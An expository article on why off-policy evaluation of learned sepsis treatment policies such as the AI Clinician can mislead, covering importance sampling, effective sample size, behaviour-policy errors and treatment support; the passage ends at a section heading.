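# Off-policy evaluation failures in medicine and what they imply for inferring human goals from recorded behaviour

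## Learning treatment policies from hospital records

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for predicting how well a decision rule would work, using only records of decisions made under another rule. It is most useful where trying the new rule could do serious harm, as in medicine. Intensive care units record pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and drug doses around the clock, and researchers have trained computer programs on these records to recommend treatments. They have then used similar records to estimate whether patients would do better on the recommended treatments than on the treatments their doctors chose. Researchers have done this for HIV and epilepsy, but sepsis is the recurring example in the literature.

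### Sepsis and its two treatments

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), reports about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation begins to fail and the organs may no longer receive enough oxygen. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and have two main ways to keep the circulation going. The computer programs are meant to improve the dosing of these two treatments.

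Intravenous fluids, usually a salt solution, add volume to the bloodstream. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, are drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels and making the heart contract more strongly. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe the response to vasopressors as nearly instantaneous. The two treatments partly substitute for each other. If a patient's blood pressure is still low after a litre of fluid, the doctor can give another litre or start a vasopressor. Both can do harm. Surplus fluid can collect in the lungs, and in one trial that Prescott and colleagues review, patients given vasopressors to reach a higher blood pressure had more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

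How much fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis, and in what order, is uncertain. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (about 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg), then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. It rates the certainty of the evidence as low for the volume and very low for the order. For patients whose circulation is still inadequate after that, it accepts either liberal or restrictive use of further fluid. The *European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) 2025 clinical practice guideline* (2025) says "up to" 30 millilitres per kilogram instead of "at least" 30.

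A trial by Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) has since compared the two approaches directly. It randomised 1,000 patients who arrived at emergency departments with septic shock to either early vasopressors with little further fluid, or more fluid with later vasopressors. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over the first 24 hours. After 90 days, the median patient in each group had spent 76 days alive and out of hospital (the confidence interval for the difference was ±2.7 days). Fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% of patients against 5.0%).

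Even with an average like this, some patients may do better on more fluid and others on earlier vasopressors. Trials are a slow way to identify these patients because there are far too many combinations of patient, dose and hour to randomise each one. Hospital records already contain tens of thousands of patients whose doctors, lacking firm guidance, treated apparently similar cases differently. Researchers hope to use this variation in place of the missing experiments.

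### States, actions, policies and values

The tools come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that such decisions differ from one-off predictions because each one affects the patient's later health and the treatment options that remain.

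A woman is in intensive care with pneumonia and falling blood pressure. Her *state* at midnight is the recorded summary of her condition, such as her age, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment her doctors choose then, for example half a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. Four hours later she is in a new state and they choose again. Her *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions, plus the final outcome.

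A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Doctors have a policy in this sense even though nobody wrote it down. The policy that the doctors in the record followed is the *behaviour policy*, and researchers usually have to estimate it from the data. For example, if 60 of 100 patients in some state received fluid alone, the best simple estimate of that action's probability in that state is 0.6. The *evaluation policy* is the new policy whose results researchers want to predict.

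The *reward* is the number that scores an outcome. In the sepsis work it is typically zero at every step until the last, when the patient's survival earns, for example, +100 and death −100. The *value* of a policy is the expected total reward if doctors followed it:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose 21% of patients die. Without discounting, the value is 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100 = 58. If the reward arrives after 13 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the value falls to about 51. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) do the same calculation for sepsis patients with the same death rate, but with $\gamma$ at 0.95, and get 30. Two values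 are therefore comparable only if they use the same reward and discount factor, and a value should not be read as a survival percentage.

Reinforcement learning normally proceeds by trial and error: a program acts, observes the reward and adjusts. Nobody can responsibly let a program experiment on septic patients, so *offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed record of past treatment to learn a policy that earns high reward. Off-policy evaluation then estimates the value of the learned policy from data that a different policy produced, because doctors can't simply follow the learned policy and count the survivors.

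Sepsis is a hard case for both tasks. Gottesman and colleagues explain in the 2018 paper that a death may come days after the decisions that contributed to it, and that short-term successes such as reaching a particular blood pressure may not correlate strongly with survival. The record has one outcome at the end of a long series of doses, with no indication of which dose mattered.

### The AI Clinician

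The debate centres on the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018). *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier learned policy for sepsis that Komorowski and Celi also worked on.

The data came from two databases. MIMIC-III, which is open, covers intensive care stays at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012 and supplied 17,083 admissions with sepsis. The eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which Philips maintains, covers hospitals across the United States and supplied 79,073 admissions from 128 intensive care units. The researchers excluded the other 331 units in eRI because those units' records of drugs and fluids were too sparse. They built the system on MIMIC-III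 and kept eRI for the final test.

For each patient, they extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values, existing illnesses and treatments received, over a window of up to 72 hours around the estimated onset of sepsis. They divided this window into 4-hour steps. When a step contained several measurements of a variable, they averaged them (as with heart rate) or added them up (as with urine output). When a measurement was missing, they carried the last one forward for a limited time, and in MIMIC-III they filled the remaining gaps with values from similar records.

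They then turned this material into states and actions. They used a clustering algorithm called k-means to sort the 4-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar ones, and each group became a state. The model therefore treated any two patients in the same group as being in the same condition, whatever their histories. Two further states stood for death and discharge. For the actions, the researchers divided the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each 4-hour step into five levels each: none, and four bands that each held a quarter of the non-zero doses. Combining the fluid and vasopressor levels gave 25 possible actions. These did not include antibiotics, ventilation or anything else done in intensive care.

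The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. In MIMIC-III, survival meant being alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. The eRI database does not record deaths after discharge, so the researchers used deaths in hospital instead. They set the discount factor at 0.99, so a late death counted almost as heavily as an early one.

Next they estimated how patients move between states by counting the moves in the record. If 100 patients in one state received a given action and 30 of them were in a certain other state four hours later, the model gives that move a probability of 0.3. They discarded moves that occurred fewer than five times and limited the program to actions that doctors had taken fairly often. They describe this as a safety measure, since it keeps the program away from actions with very little data.

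With these probabilities in hand, a standard method called policy iteration finds the best policy for the model. It starts from a random policy and computes the value of every state under it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s',s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

$T(s',s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives action $a$ will next be in state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving there. A state's value is the expected next reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The method then assigns each state the action with the highest expected value, recomputes all the values, and repeats until no change of action helps. The final reward of +100 or −100 therefore affects the choice of action even in the first hours.

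The result depends on chance variation in the clustering and on which patients are in the training set, so the researchers built 500 models, each trained on a different random 80% of the MIMIC-III patients. They used the remaining 20% to estimate the value of each learned policy by weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that gives a patient more weight the more closely the doctors' actions agree with the policy. They repeated each estimate on many random resamples of the patients to get a 95% confidence interval, and kept the model whose interval had the highest lower end.

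On the eRI patients, the median estimate was 84.5 for the chosen AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy. The middle half of the resampled estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7 for the AI policy and from 54.7 to 58.8 for the doctors' policy.

On average, the AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have had patients in eRI on a vasopressor 30% of the time, compared with the actual 17%. Peake and colleagues later moved treatment in the same direction in their trial's early-vasopressor group, but the trial applied a protocol to emergency patients in shock and did not test the AI Clinician's recommendations.

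Doctors gave close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended amount of fluid 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, and it rose the further doses were above or below them.

The AI Clinician paper reports that the value of the program's treatment was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians" and that its recommendations could improve patient outcomes. It adds that cutting sepsis deaths by even a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide, but it does not claim that the program had saved any. The paper calls for clinical trials with real-time data and lists several limitations. Some hospitals and patients were left out because their data were poor, the two databases defined survival differently, and the program had some laboratory results earlier than the doctors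 could have seen them.

After Jeter and colleagues disputed the evaluation, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues restated the limits of their work more bluntly in a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They called the work a proof of concept and the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that doses patients directly. They stressed that they had tested it only on past records. They also maintained that the approach could narrow the wide variation in how doctors treat sepsis.

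### Two questions about the same records

The AI Clinician was built to compare treatment policies, which requires first defining what makes one better than another. Komorowski and colleagues defined this with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. They then searched for the policy that scores highest under that definition and estimated its score.

The same trajectories can also be used to infer what the clinicians were trying to achieve. Here the reward is unknown, and the actions are the evidence for it. A doctor who holds back fluid from a patient with a weak heart may be weighing the risk of flooded lungs against the risk of low blood pressure, and a long enough record of such choices might reveal how much weight the doctor gives each risk. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer, from a person's actions in various states, the reward that this person (the *demonstrator*)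 seems to have been pursuing. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and learns how to act. It has its own limits, since different goals can lead to the same actions.

In practice, researchers cannot always separate the two questions. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer aiming at survival and the program would have learned spurious actions from their decisions. The database had no simple label for these cases, so the researchers inferred the change of goal from the patient's doses and death. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors at some point, were off them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours.

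## Importance sampling and the patients it leaves out

The estimate of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy came from weighted importance sampling, and many later sepsis studies use the same family of methods. Importance sampling reweights the patients recorded under one policy so that their records can stand in for those of another. When the two policies differ a lot, nearly all the weight can fall on a handful of patients, who tend to be unusual.

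### How the reweighting works

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, and 60 of them received fluid alone while 40 received fluid and a vasopressor. A researcher wants to know how such patients would do if doctors always gave both. The estimate uses only the 40 who received both, because nobody knows how the other 60 would have done on the vasopressor. Each of the 40 therefore has to stand for 1/0.4 = 2.5 patients. The AI Clinician's rewards are +100 for survival and −100 for death, so if 30 of the 40 survived, the estimated value is 2.5 × (30 × 100 − 10 × 100) / 100 = 50, which corresponds to a survival rate of 75%.

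The same idea extends to a whole stay. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of a trajectory $H$ is

$$P_{\pi}(H)=p(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1},s_t,a_t)$$

Here $p(s_0)$ is the probability of the patient's first state and $T$ is the probability of each move to the next state. Both describe patients and not doctors, so they are the same whichever policy chooses the treatments. They cancel when one divides the trajectory's probability under the evaluation policy $\pi_e$ by its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$:

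$$w(H)=\frac{P_{\pi_e}(H)}{P_{\pi_b}(H)}=\frac{\pi_e(a_0\mid s_0)}{\pi_b(a_0\mid s_0)}\times\frac{\pi_e(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi_b(a_1\mid s_1)}\times\cdots$$

This product is the importance weight. The cancellation is the great attraction of the method, because it means that researchers don't need a model of how patients respond to treatment. The basic estimator multiplies each patient's total reward $R(H_n)$ by the patient's weight and averages over all $N$ patients:

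$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{w(H_1)R(H_1)+w(H_2)R(H_2)+\dots+w(H_N)R(H_N)}{N}$$

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many imaginary records of the same size would equal the true value. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[w(H)R(H)\big]=\sum_H P_{\pi_b}(H)\,\frac{P_{\pi_e}(H)}{P_{\pi_b}(H)}\,R(H)=\sum_H P_{\pi_e}(H)\,R(H)=V^{\pi_e}$$

This only works if doctors at least sometimes take every action the evaluation policy might choose. Otherwise some trajectories have zero probability under the behaviour policy and drop out of the first sum. The behaviour policy's probabilities also have to be correct, and the state has to include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Even when all of this holds, unbiasedness only means that the estimates are correct on average, and any single estimate can still be very far from the truth.

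### What the variants trade away

Gottesman and colleagues tried several versions of the estimator on 19,275 sepsis patients, using 750 states, as in the AI Clinician. They split the patients at random into training and test sets 50 times, learned a policy from each training set and estimated its value on the test set. The true value had to lie between −100 and +100, but the unweighted estimates missed this range by many orders of magnitude.

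Weighted importance sampling avoids such absurd results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_n w(H_n)R(H_n)}{\sum_n w(H_n)}$$

The result is an average of rewards that patients really had, so it always falls within the possible range. But the estimator is biased in small samples, although the bias disappears as the number of patients grows. If a single patient holds all the weight, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome. An estimate can therefore look sensible while depending on very little data, and Gottesman and colleagues warn that wild unweighted estimates are a reason to distrust the weighted ones too.

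Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the time of that reward, so a disagreement on day three doesn't affect the weight of a reward from day one. This would help in diabetes care, where a program could earn a reward for every interval in which blood glucose stays in range. It does little for sepsis, because the only reward comes at the end of the stay and is multiplied by all the ratios.

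Doubly robust estimators add a model that predicts future reward. For a single decision, the formula is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big[\hat V(s_n)+w_n\big(R_n-\hat Q(s_n,a_n)\big)\Big]$$

$\hat Q(s,a)$ is the reward the model predicts after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the average prediction over the actions the evaluation policy would choose. Every patient contributes a prediction, and the weights apply only to the model's errors. If the model is good, these errors are small and the estimate varies much less. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the weights are right.

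When few patients have any weight, though, there is little data to correct the model. In the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, the model alone gave the learned policy a value of about 70. With their discount factor and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50, so 70 would require much shorter stays as well as no deaths. The weighted doubly robust estimator retained some of this overestimate and gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy. Weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no such model, gave a wider spread of estimates, in which the learned policy no longer appeared better.

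### How few patients match

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend one action in each state. If the doctor did something else even once, the ratio for that step is zero, which makes the whole product zero and removes the patient from the estimate.

Over many decisions, these disagreements exclude most patients. Suppose that doctors agree with a fixed policy 70% of the time, independently at each of 13 decisions. A patient's treatment then has a 0.7¹³, or about 1%, chance of matching the policy throughout. In a test set of 3,855 patients, about 37 would remain, each representing about 103 patients. If 79% of those 37 survived, the 95% confidence interval for survival would be about ±13 percentage points, which is far too wide to detect a realistic improvement in sepsis care. About 980 patients would remain with 90% agreement, and probably none with 50%.

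Gottesman and colleagues had a test set of exactly this size and found that, on average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Even the deterministic policy closest to the doctors' own, which always takes the action doctors took most often in each state, matched only 167 patients.

The patients who remained were also unrepresentative. Those who matched the learned policy had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, and those who matched the doctors' most common actions for 6, compared with 13 for the whole group. Longer stays are less likely to match because the chances of agreement at each step are multiplied together. At 70% agreement per decision, a patient with three decisions has a 34% chance of matching throughout, about 35 times the chance of a patient with 13. In principle, the weights correct for this by counting long-stay patients who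 match much more heavily, but they can't do so if no long-stay patient matches.

Gottesman and colleagues call their figure of 25 the "effective sample size", but it is a plain count of patients with non-zero weight. Researchers more often use Kish's formula, which *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after stroke, also applies:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

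If 25 patients have equal weights, the formula gives 25. If 24 of them have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, it gives 124²/10,024, or about 1.5. Kish's effective sample size is never higher than the number of patients. In the stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), it was 93.6 for 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The study cites 10% as a common rule of thumb for a reliable estimate.

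One standard remedy, which Gottesman and colleagues recommend, is to evaluate policies that allow several actions in each state, because more patients then receive some weight. Suppose the policy in the 70% example now takes its preferred action 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining actions in the same proportions as the doctors. All 3,855 patients now have a non-zero weight, but Kish's effective sample size rises only from about 37 to about 48. A substantial gain requires a policy closer to what doctors do.

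### The zero-drug dispute

The AI Clinician paper compared its policies with two controls, one that chose treatments at random and one that never gave fluid or vasopressors. In most of the 500 runs, the zero-drug policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Jeter and colleagues wrote that the result "does not pass the smell test" and concluded that something was wrong with either the model or the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same problem in their tests, where never treating anyone seemed to outperform every other policy under weighted per-decision importance sampling.

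In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill and 200 severely ill. Doctors treat half of the mild patients and all of the severe ones. Mild patients survive 95% of the time with or without treatment, and severe patients survive 40% of the time with it. Overall survival is 84%, so if survival earns a reward of 100 and death −100, the doctors' policy has a value of 68. To evaluate the zero-drug policy, importance sampling uses the 400 untreated mild patients and gives each a weight of 2. The weighted estimate is 90. The record contains no untreated severe patients, and the weighted estimator in effect assumes that they would do as well as the mild ones. The unweighted estimate is 72 because it gives the missing patients a reward of zero, halfway between the rewards for survival and death. One warning sign is that the average weight across all 1,000 patients, which should be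 close to 1, is 0.8.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues gave essentially this explanation. When weighted importance sampling is used to evaluate the zero-drug policy, it discards every patient who received either drug, so the estimate covers only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI policy's estimate has the same problem, arguing that a prominent bias towards healthy patients would make the AI policy recommend no treatment most of the time, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

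Jeter and colleagues are right that the evaluation method can rank a policy above the doctors merely because of which patients remain after weighting. Both sides accept that this happened with the zero-drug policy, and Jeter and colleagues have good reason to ask whether it also happened with the AI policy. They write that the AI Clinician "does not get graded on the tough cases", because a patient who dies after treatment that differs from the AI's recommendations counts fully towards the doctors' value and hardly at all towards the AI's.

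They go too far in suggesting that the program could learn to avoid treating very sick patients to escape blame for their deaths. Importance sampling only scored the AI Clinician's finished policies, and a program can't learn to exploit a score that isn't used in its training. The researchers did use the score to choose among 500 models, and picking the highest of 500 noisy scores favours models that happened to match the treatment of patients who did well by chance. The eRI test protects against that sort of luck because its patients were new, but not against a tilt towards healthier patients that occurs in both databases.

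The reply by Komorowski and colleagues has a similar gap. Their argument would work if they had trained the program to maximise the importance-sampling score, because a strong tilt would then have pushed the program towards giving no treatment. They didn't train it that way, so its recommendations are little evidence of which patients contributed most to its score. A policy can recommend vasopressors for everyone in shock even when its estimated value comes from patients who never went into shock.

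Komorowski and colleagues also report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients in the training data had received the recommended action. This is a fair answer to the charge that the program's recommendations are outlandish, but it concerns single decisions, and importance weights depend on whole stays. Doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid 36% of the time, so they matched the recommendations for both drugs at most that often. If they matched both 36% of the time and each decision were independent, about two in a million patients with 13 decisions would match throughout. Agreement surely clusters within patients, so the real number is higher, but the patients who match throughout are probably those whose condition and treatment hardly change.

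Komorowski and colleagues have the better case on the attempted replication. Jeter and colleagues trained their own model on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs and 40% of whom died. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their program advised no treatment. One example from a different model trained on different patients can't show how the AI Clinician behaves. Nor does the example account for the zero-drug result, since nobody in that group went without drugs. Their one-hour steps also create four times as many decisions, which worsens the problem of multiplying ratios.

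Judging whether the AI policy's estimate can be trusted would require knowing how many patients contributed to it, how long they stayed and how sick they were. The answer is unlikely to be reassuring, because the 25 matching patients that Gottesman and colleagues found came from the same database and a policy learned with the same number of states. That group included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal of the AI Clinician team. Komorowski and colleagues themselves concede that weighted importance sampling and its confidence intervals may be biased, and that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem".

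### U-shaped plots

The AI Clinician paper found that mortality was lowest where doses matched the policy's recommendations, a result that doesn't require importance weights. Mortality plotted against the gap between the actual and recommended dose forms a U-shaped curve with its lowest point near zero. This curve alone doesn't show that patients do best when doctors follow the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues drew this plot for a policy they had learned, for one that picks doses at random, and for one that never treats anybody. All three curves had the U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

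Under the no-treatment policy, the recommended dose is always zero, so the gap between the recommended and actual doses is the actual dose. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap whether the drug helps, harms or does nothing.

The other policies produce nearly the same plot because of how researchers group the doses. Each of the four non-zero levels holds a quarter of the non-zero doses, but most doses are small and a few are very large. On the scale of the plot, the typical dose in every level except the highest is close to zero. If a patient received 100 units and a policy recommended 0, 2 or 5, the gap would be 100, 98 or 95. Only a recommendation at the highest level makes a visible difference. Levels of equal width would reduce this effect, but nearly all patients would then fall into the lowest few, leaving very few of the sickest in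 each higher level. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots and suggest asking clinicians whether the recommendations make sense.

The random policy is an easy control to add to other evaluations, and it has sometimes matched the doctors or beaten learned policies. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. In some of them, random baselines beat the learned policies, depending on the evaluation method and the reward. In *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulation built from MIMIC-III, random treatment and the doctors' estimated policy both score 0.78, while the best possible policy scores 0.88. The paper attributes the tie to the simulation having few examples of bad treatment to learn from, because trained physicians made few poor decisions. *Offline Deep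 Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) also scores policies by simulation on MIMIC-III data, but with a different reward, and there the random policy does much worse than the doctors (−8.27 against −5.59). The learned policy scores −5.33. A simulation that scores random treatment as highly as the doctors' is a poor test of a new policy, but one that separates them may still be wrong about a difference as small as the 0.26 between the learned policy and the doctors.

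### Errors in the estimated behaviour policy

The denominators of every importance weight are estimates of how likely doctors were to take each action, and errors in these estimates multiply across decisions. Suppose that doctors take the recommended action with probability 0.70 at each decision, but the estimate is 0.64. Each ratio is then about 9% too high, and after 13 decisions the weight is 3.2 times too high. The same absolute error matters more for rare actions. If the true probability is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.04, the weight is 2.5 times too high after one decision. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that changes every patient's weight by the same factor, but not errors that differ between mild and severe cases.

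Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured the effect of errors in the estimated probabilities, using a simulation where they knew the true ones. An agent moved around a map for 15 steps, choosing among five moves. An average error of only 0.06 could change the estimated value by more than 50%.

Calibration matters here. If a model is well calibrated, doctors take an action in 30% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 0.3. A model can be good at guessing the most likely action and still be badly calibrated. Raghu and colleagues compared several models on sepsis records, including a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar recorded cases and counts what doctors did in them. They measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the actual treatment of similar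 patients in a held-out set, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For the least severe cases, the distance was 0.213 for the neural network and 0.129 for the nearest-neighbour model. For the most severe cases, where treatment matters most, the distances rose to 0.426 and 0.199.

That comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour model, since the benchmark itself consists of nearest neighbours. But Raghu and colleagues also ran a test based on outcomes. They divided the patients into two groups, treated the doctors' policy in one group as the evaluation policy, estimated its value from the other group, and compared the estimate with the first group's actual outcomes. They used a form of weighted importance sampling that compares only patients with stays of equal length. With random groups, the mean squared error was 2.48 for the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 for the neural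 network. When the groups differed in their use of vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. With a doubly robust estimator, the choice between the two models hardly mattered, because the reward model largely determined the result. All of these evaluation policies were fairly close to ordinary practice, so a learned policy would be a harder test.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating the behaviour policy's probabilities from the same data often gives a smaller error than using the true ones. Suppose we are evaluating a policy that always gives a drug. Doctors gave it with probability 0.5, but by chance only 40 of 100 patients received it. The true probability gives each of the 40 a weight of 2, so together they stand for 80 patients. The observed frequency of 0.4 gives each a weight of 2.5, so they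 stand for all 100. This doesn't contradict Raghu and colleagues, who were concerned with models that get the probabilities systematically wrong for some kinds of patient.

Some researchers try to correct the weights after estimating them. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a correction that cut the average error in estimated values from 2.99 to 0.71 on one set of standard benchmarks and from 0.176 to 0.110 on another. The benchmarks were control tasks, not patient data, and no correction can supply outcomes that are missing from the record.

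Medical statisticians routinely check estimated treatment probabilities by testing covariate balance. If the probabilities are right, then after weighting, patients who received different treatments should look alike in age, blood pressure and every other recorded characteristic. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied this check to the usual sepsis setup with 25 actions and up to 18 steps. They had to build the behaviour model themselves because the sepsis studies they followed had none. On test data, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps, or about eight hours. When they considered only fluid, with five possible actions, the improvement lasted four steps.

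Spear and colleagues also found that two common ways of limiting large weights make the balance check useless. Clipping, which caps the weights, and dividing by their sum both seemed to produce good balance throughout the stay. But with clipping, nearly every weight reaches the cap late in a stay, so almost all patients have the same weight and the comparison is effectively unweighted. The researchers conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the existing checks don't work for such long sequences. In the second case, there would be no way to tell whether the studies are biased.

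### Diagnostics in recent sepsis studies

Researchers now report more of these diagnostics than the AI Clinician paper did, though studies differ in what they measure. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) gives an effective sample size beside each estimated value. These range from roughly 200 to 380 patients, a much stronger basis for an estimate than 25. The study estimates the doctors' policy from the 100 nearest neighbours, as Raghu and colleagues suggested, and repeats the evaluation with other behaviour models.

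*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports the calibration of its behaviour models and builds its candidate policies from the doctors' own behaviour, so the candidates stay close to what doctors did. It also follows sepsis patients for at most 24 hours. With about six 4-hour decisions instead of 13, a policy that matches doctors 70% of the time would keep about 12% of patients instead of 1%, but the study can only evaluate the first day of treatment.

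Other studies report how unusual individual recommendations are. In *ClinSDT* (2026), 4.84% of the learned policy's actions fall outside the range of recorded practice, and its doses vary about as much as the doctors' doses. These figures don't show how many whole stays match. If decisions are independent, a 4.84% rate means that nearly half of all 13-step stays contain at least one action outside the range.

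Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) report the most complete diagnostics in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained a language model to imitate doctors, had it propose eight candidate treatments at each step, and used a separate model of long-term outcomes to choose among them. The weighted doubly robust estimate on 500 test patients, with survival scored as +1 and death as −1, was 0.881 for this policy and 0.667 for the doctors. The difference of 0.214 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300, which looks like solid evidence of an improvement.

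However, the effective sample size by Kish's formula was 1.9 of 500. One patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight, even though Pei and colleagues had capped the ratio at each step. The cap affected 47% of the ratios. The confidence interval comes from resampling the same 500 patients while keeping the fitted models fixed, so it can't reflect what might have happened to the kinds of patient who barely count in the estimate. Pei and colleagues note that the problem is common and cite a 2024 sepsis study by Lee and colleagues with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531.

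Their control policies indicate how large the error might be. A policy that only imitates doctors should have about the same value as the doctors, 0.667. The estimate for the language model without the selection step was −0.108, and the estimate for a simpler imitation model was −0.481, with an effective sample size of 2.46. These errors are several times larger than the improvement of 0.214. Another version of the main policy scored 1.022, above the maximum possible value of 1. Pei and colleagues also point to a second estimate, from fitted Q-evaluation, that favours their policy, but it isn't fully independent because the doubly robust estimate uses the same predictions.

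At a second hospital, with 571 patients, Pei and colleagues dealt with the problem before estimating anything. They considered only vasopressors and blended each new policy with the doctors' policy. In validation data, they required an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients at every step and allowed no patient more than 10% of the weight. Under these rules the estimated improvement fell to 0.058, with a confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The hospital, patients and set of actions were also different, so the stricter rules may not explain the whole drop. The blended policy is also more cautious than the one they set out to test. But the estimate is based on a reasonable number of patients, and it doesn't show that the new policy is better than the doctors' policy.

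## Treatments that clinicians rarely gave

When doctors rarely did what a policy recommends, importance sampling discards most of the patients, and analysts can see from the small effective sample size that the estimate rests on little data. Methods that predict outcomes lack this warning sign because they produce a value for every treatment in every state, whether the record holds hundreds of examples or none. A program that picks the treatment with the highest predicted value will often pick one that has very little data behind it.

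### Support

The *support* of a record in a given state is the set of actions that doctors took often enough in that state for the record to show the results. Researchers choose the threshold. In *ICU-Sepsis*, the simulation built from MIMIC-III, an action has support if doctors took it more than 20 times in that state. A treatment can have support in one state but not in another. For example, high doses of vasopressor are common in septic shock but very rare in patients with normal blood pressure.

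Suppose that 200 patients in severe shock are in the same state. Doctors gave 150 of them a high dose of vasopressor, and 60 survived (40%). They gave 48 a low dose, and 18 survived (about 38%). The other two received no vasopressor, and both survived. A program that chose the treatment with the highest observed survival rate would withhold the drug. But two survivors out of two are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from 16% to 100%, so withholding the drug could be much better or much worse than giving it. If doctors had withheld it from 50 comparable patients and only 5 had survived, that would be evidence of harm.

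The rarity of a treatment is weak evidence that it is worse than the usual one, because doctors' choices reflect training and trial results that are not in the record. For example, doctors expect patients in severe shock to die without vasopressors, so they hardly ever withhold them. But doctors may also avoid a treatment because it is new, expensive or unfamiliar, and such a treatment could be better than the usual one. Counting how often each treatment was given does not distinguish between these reasons.

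### How maximisation selects errors

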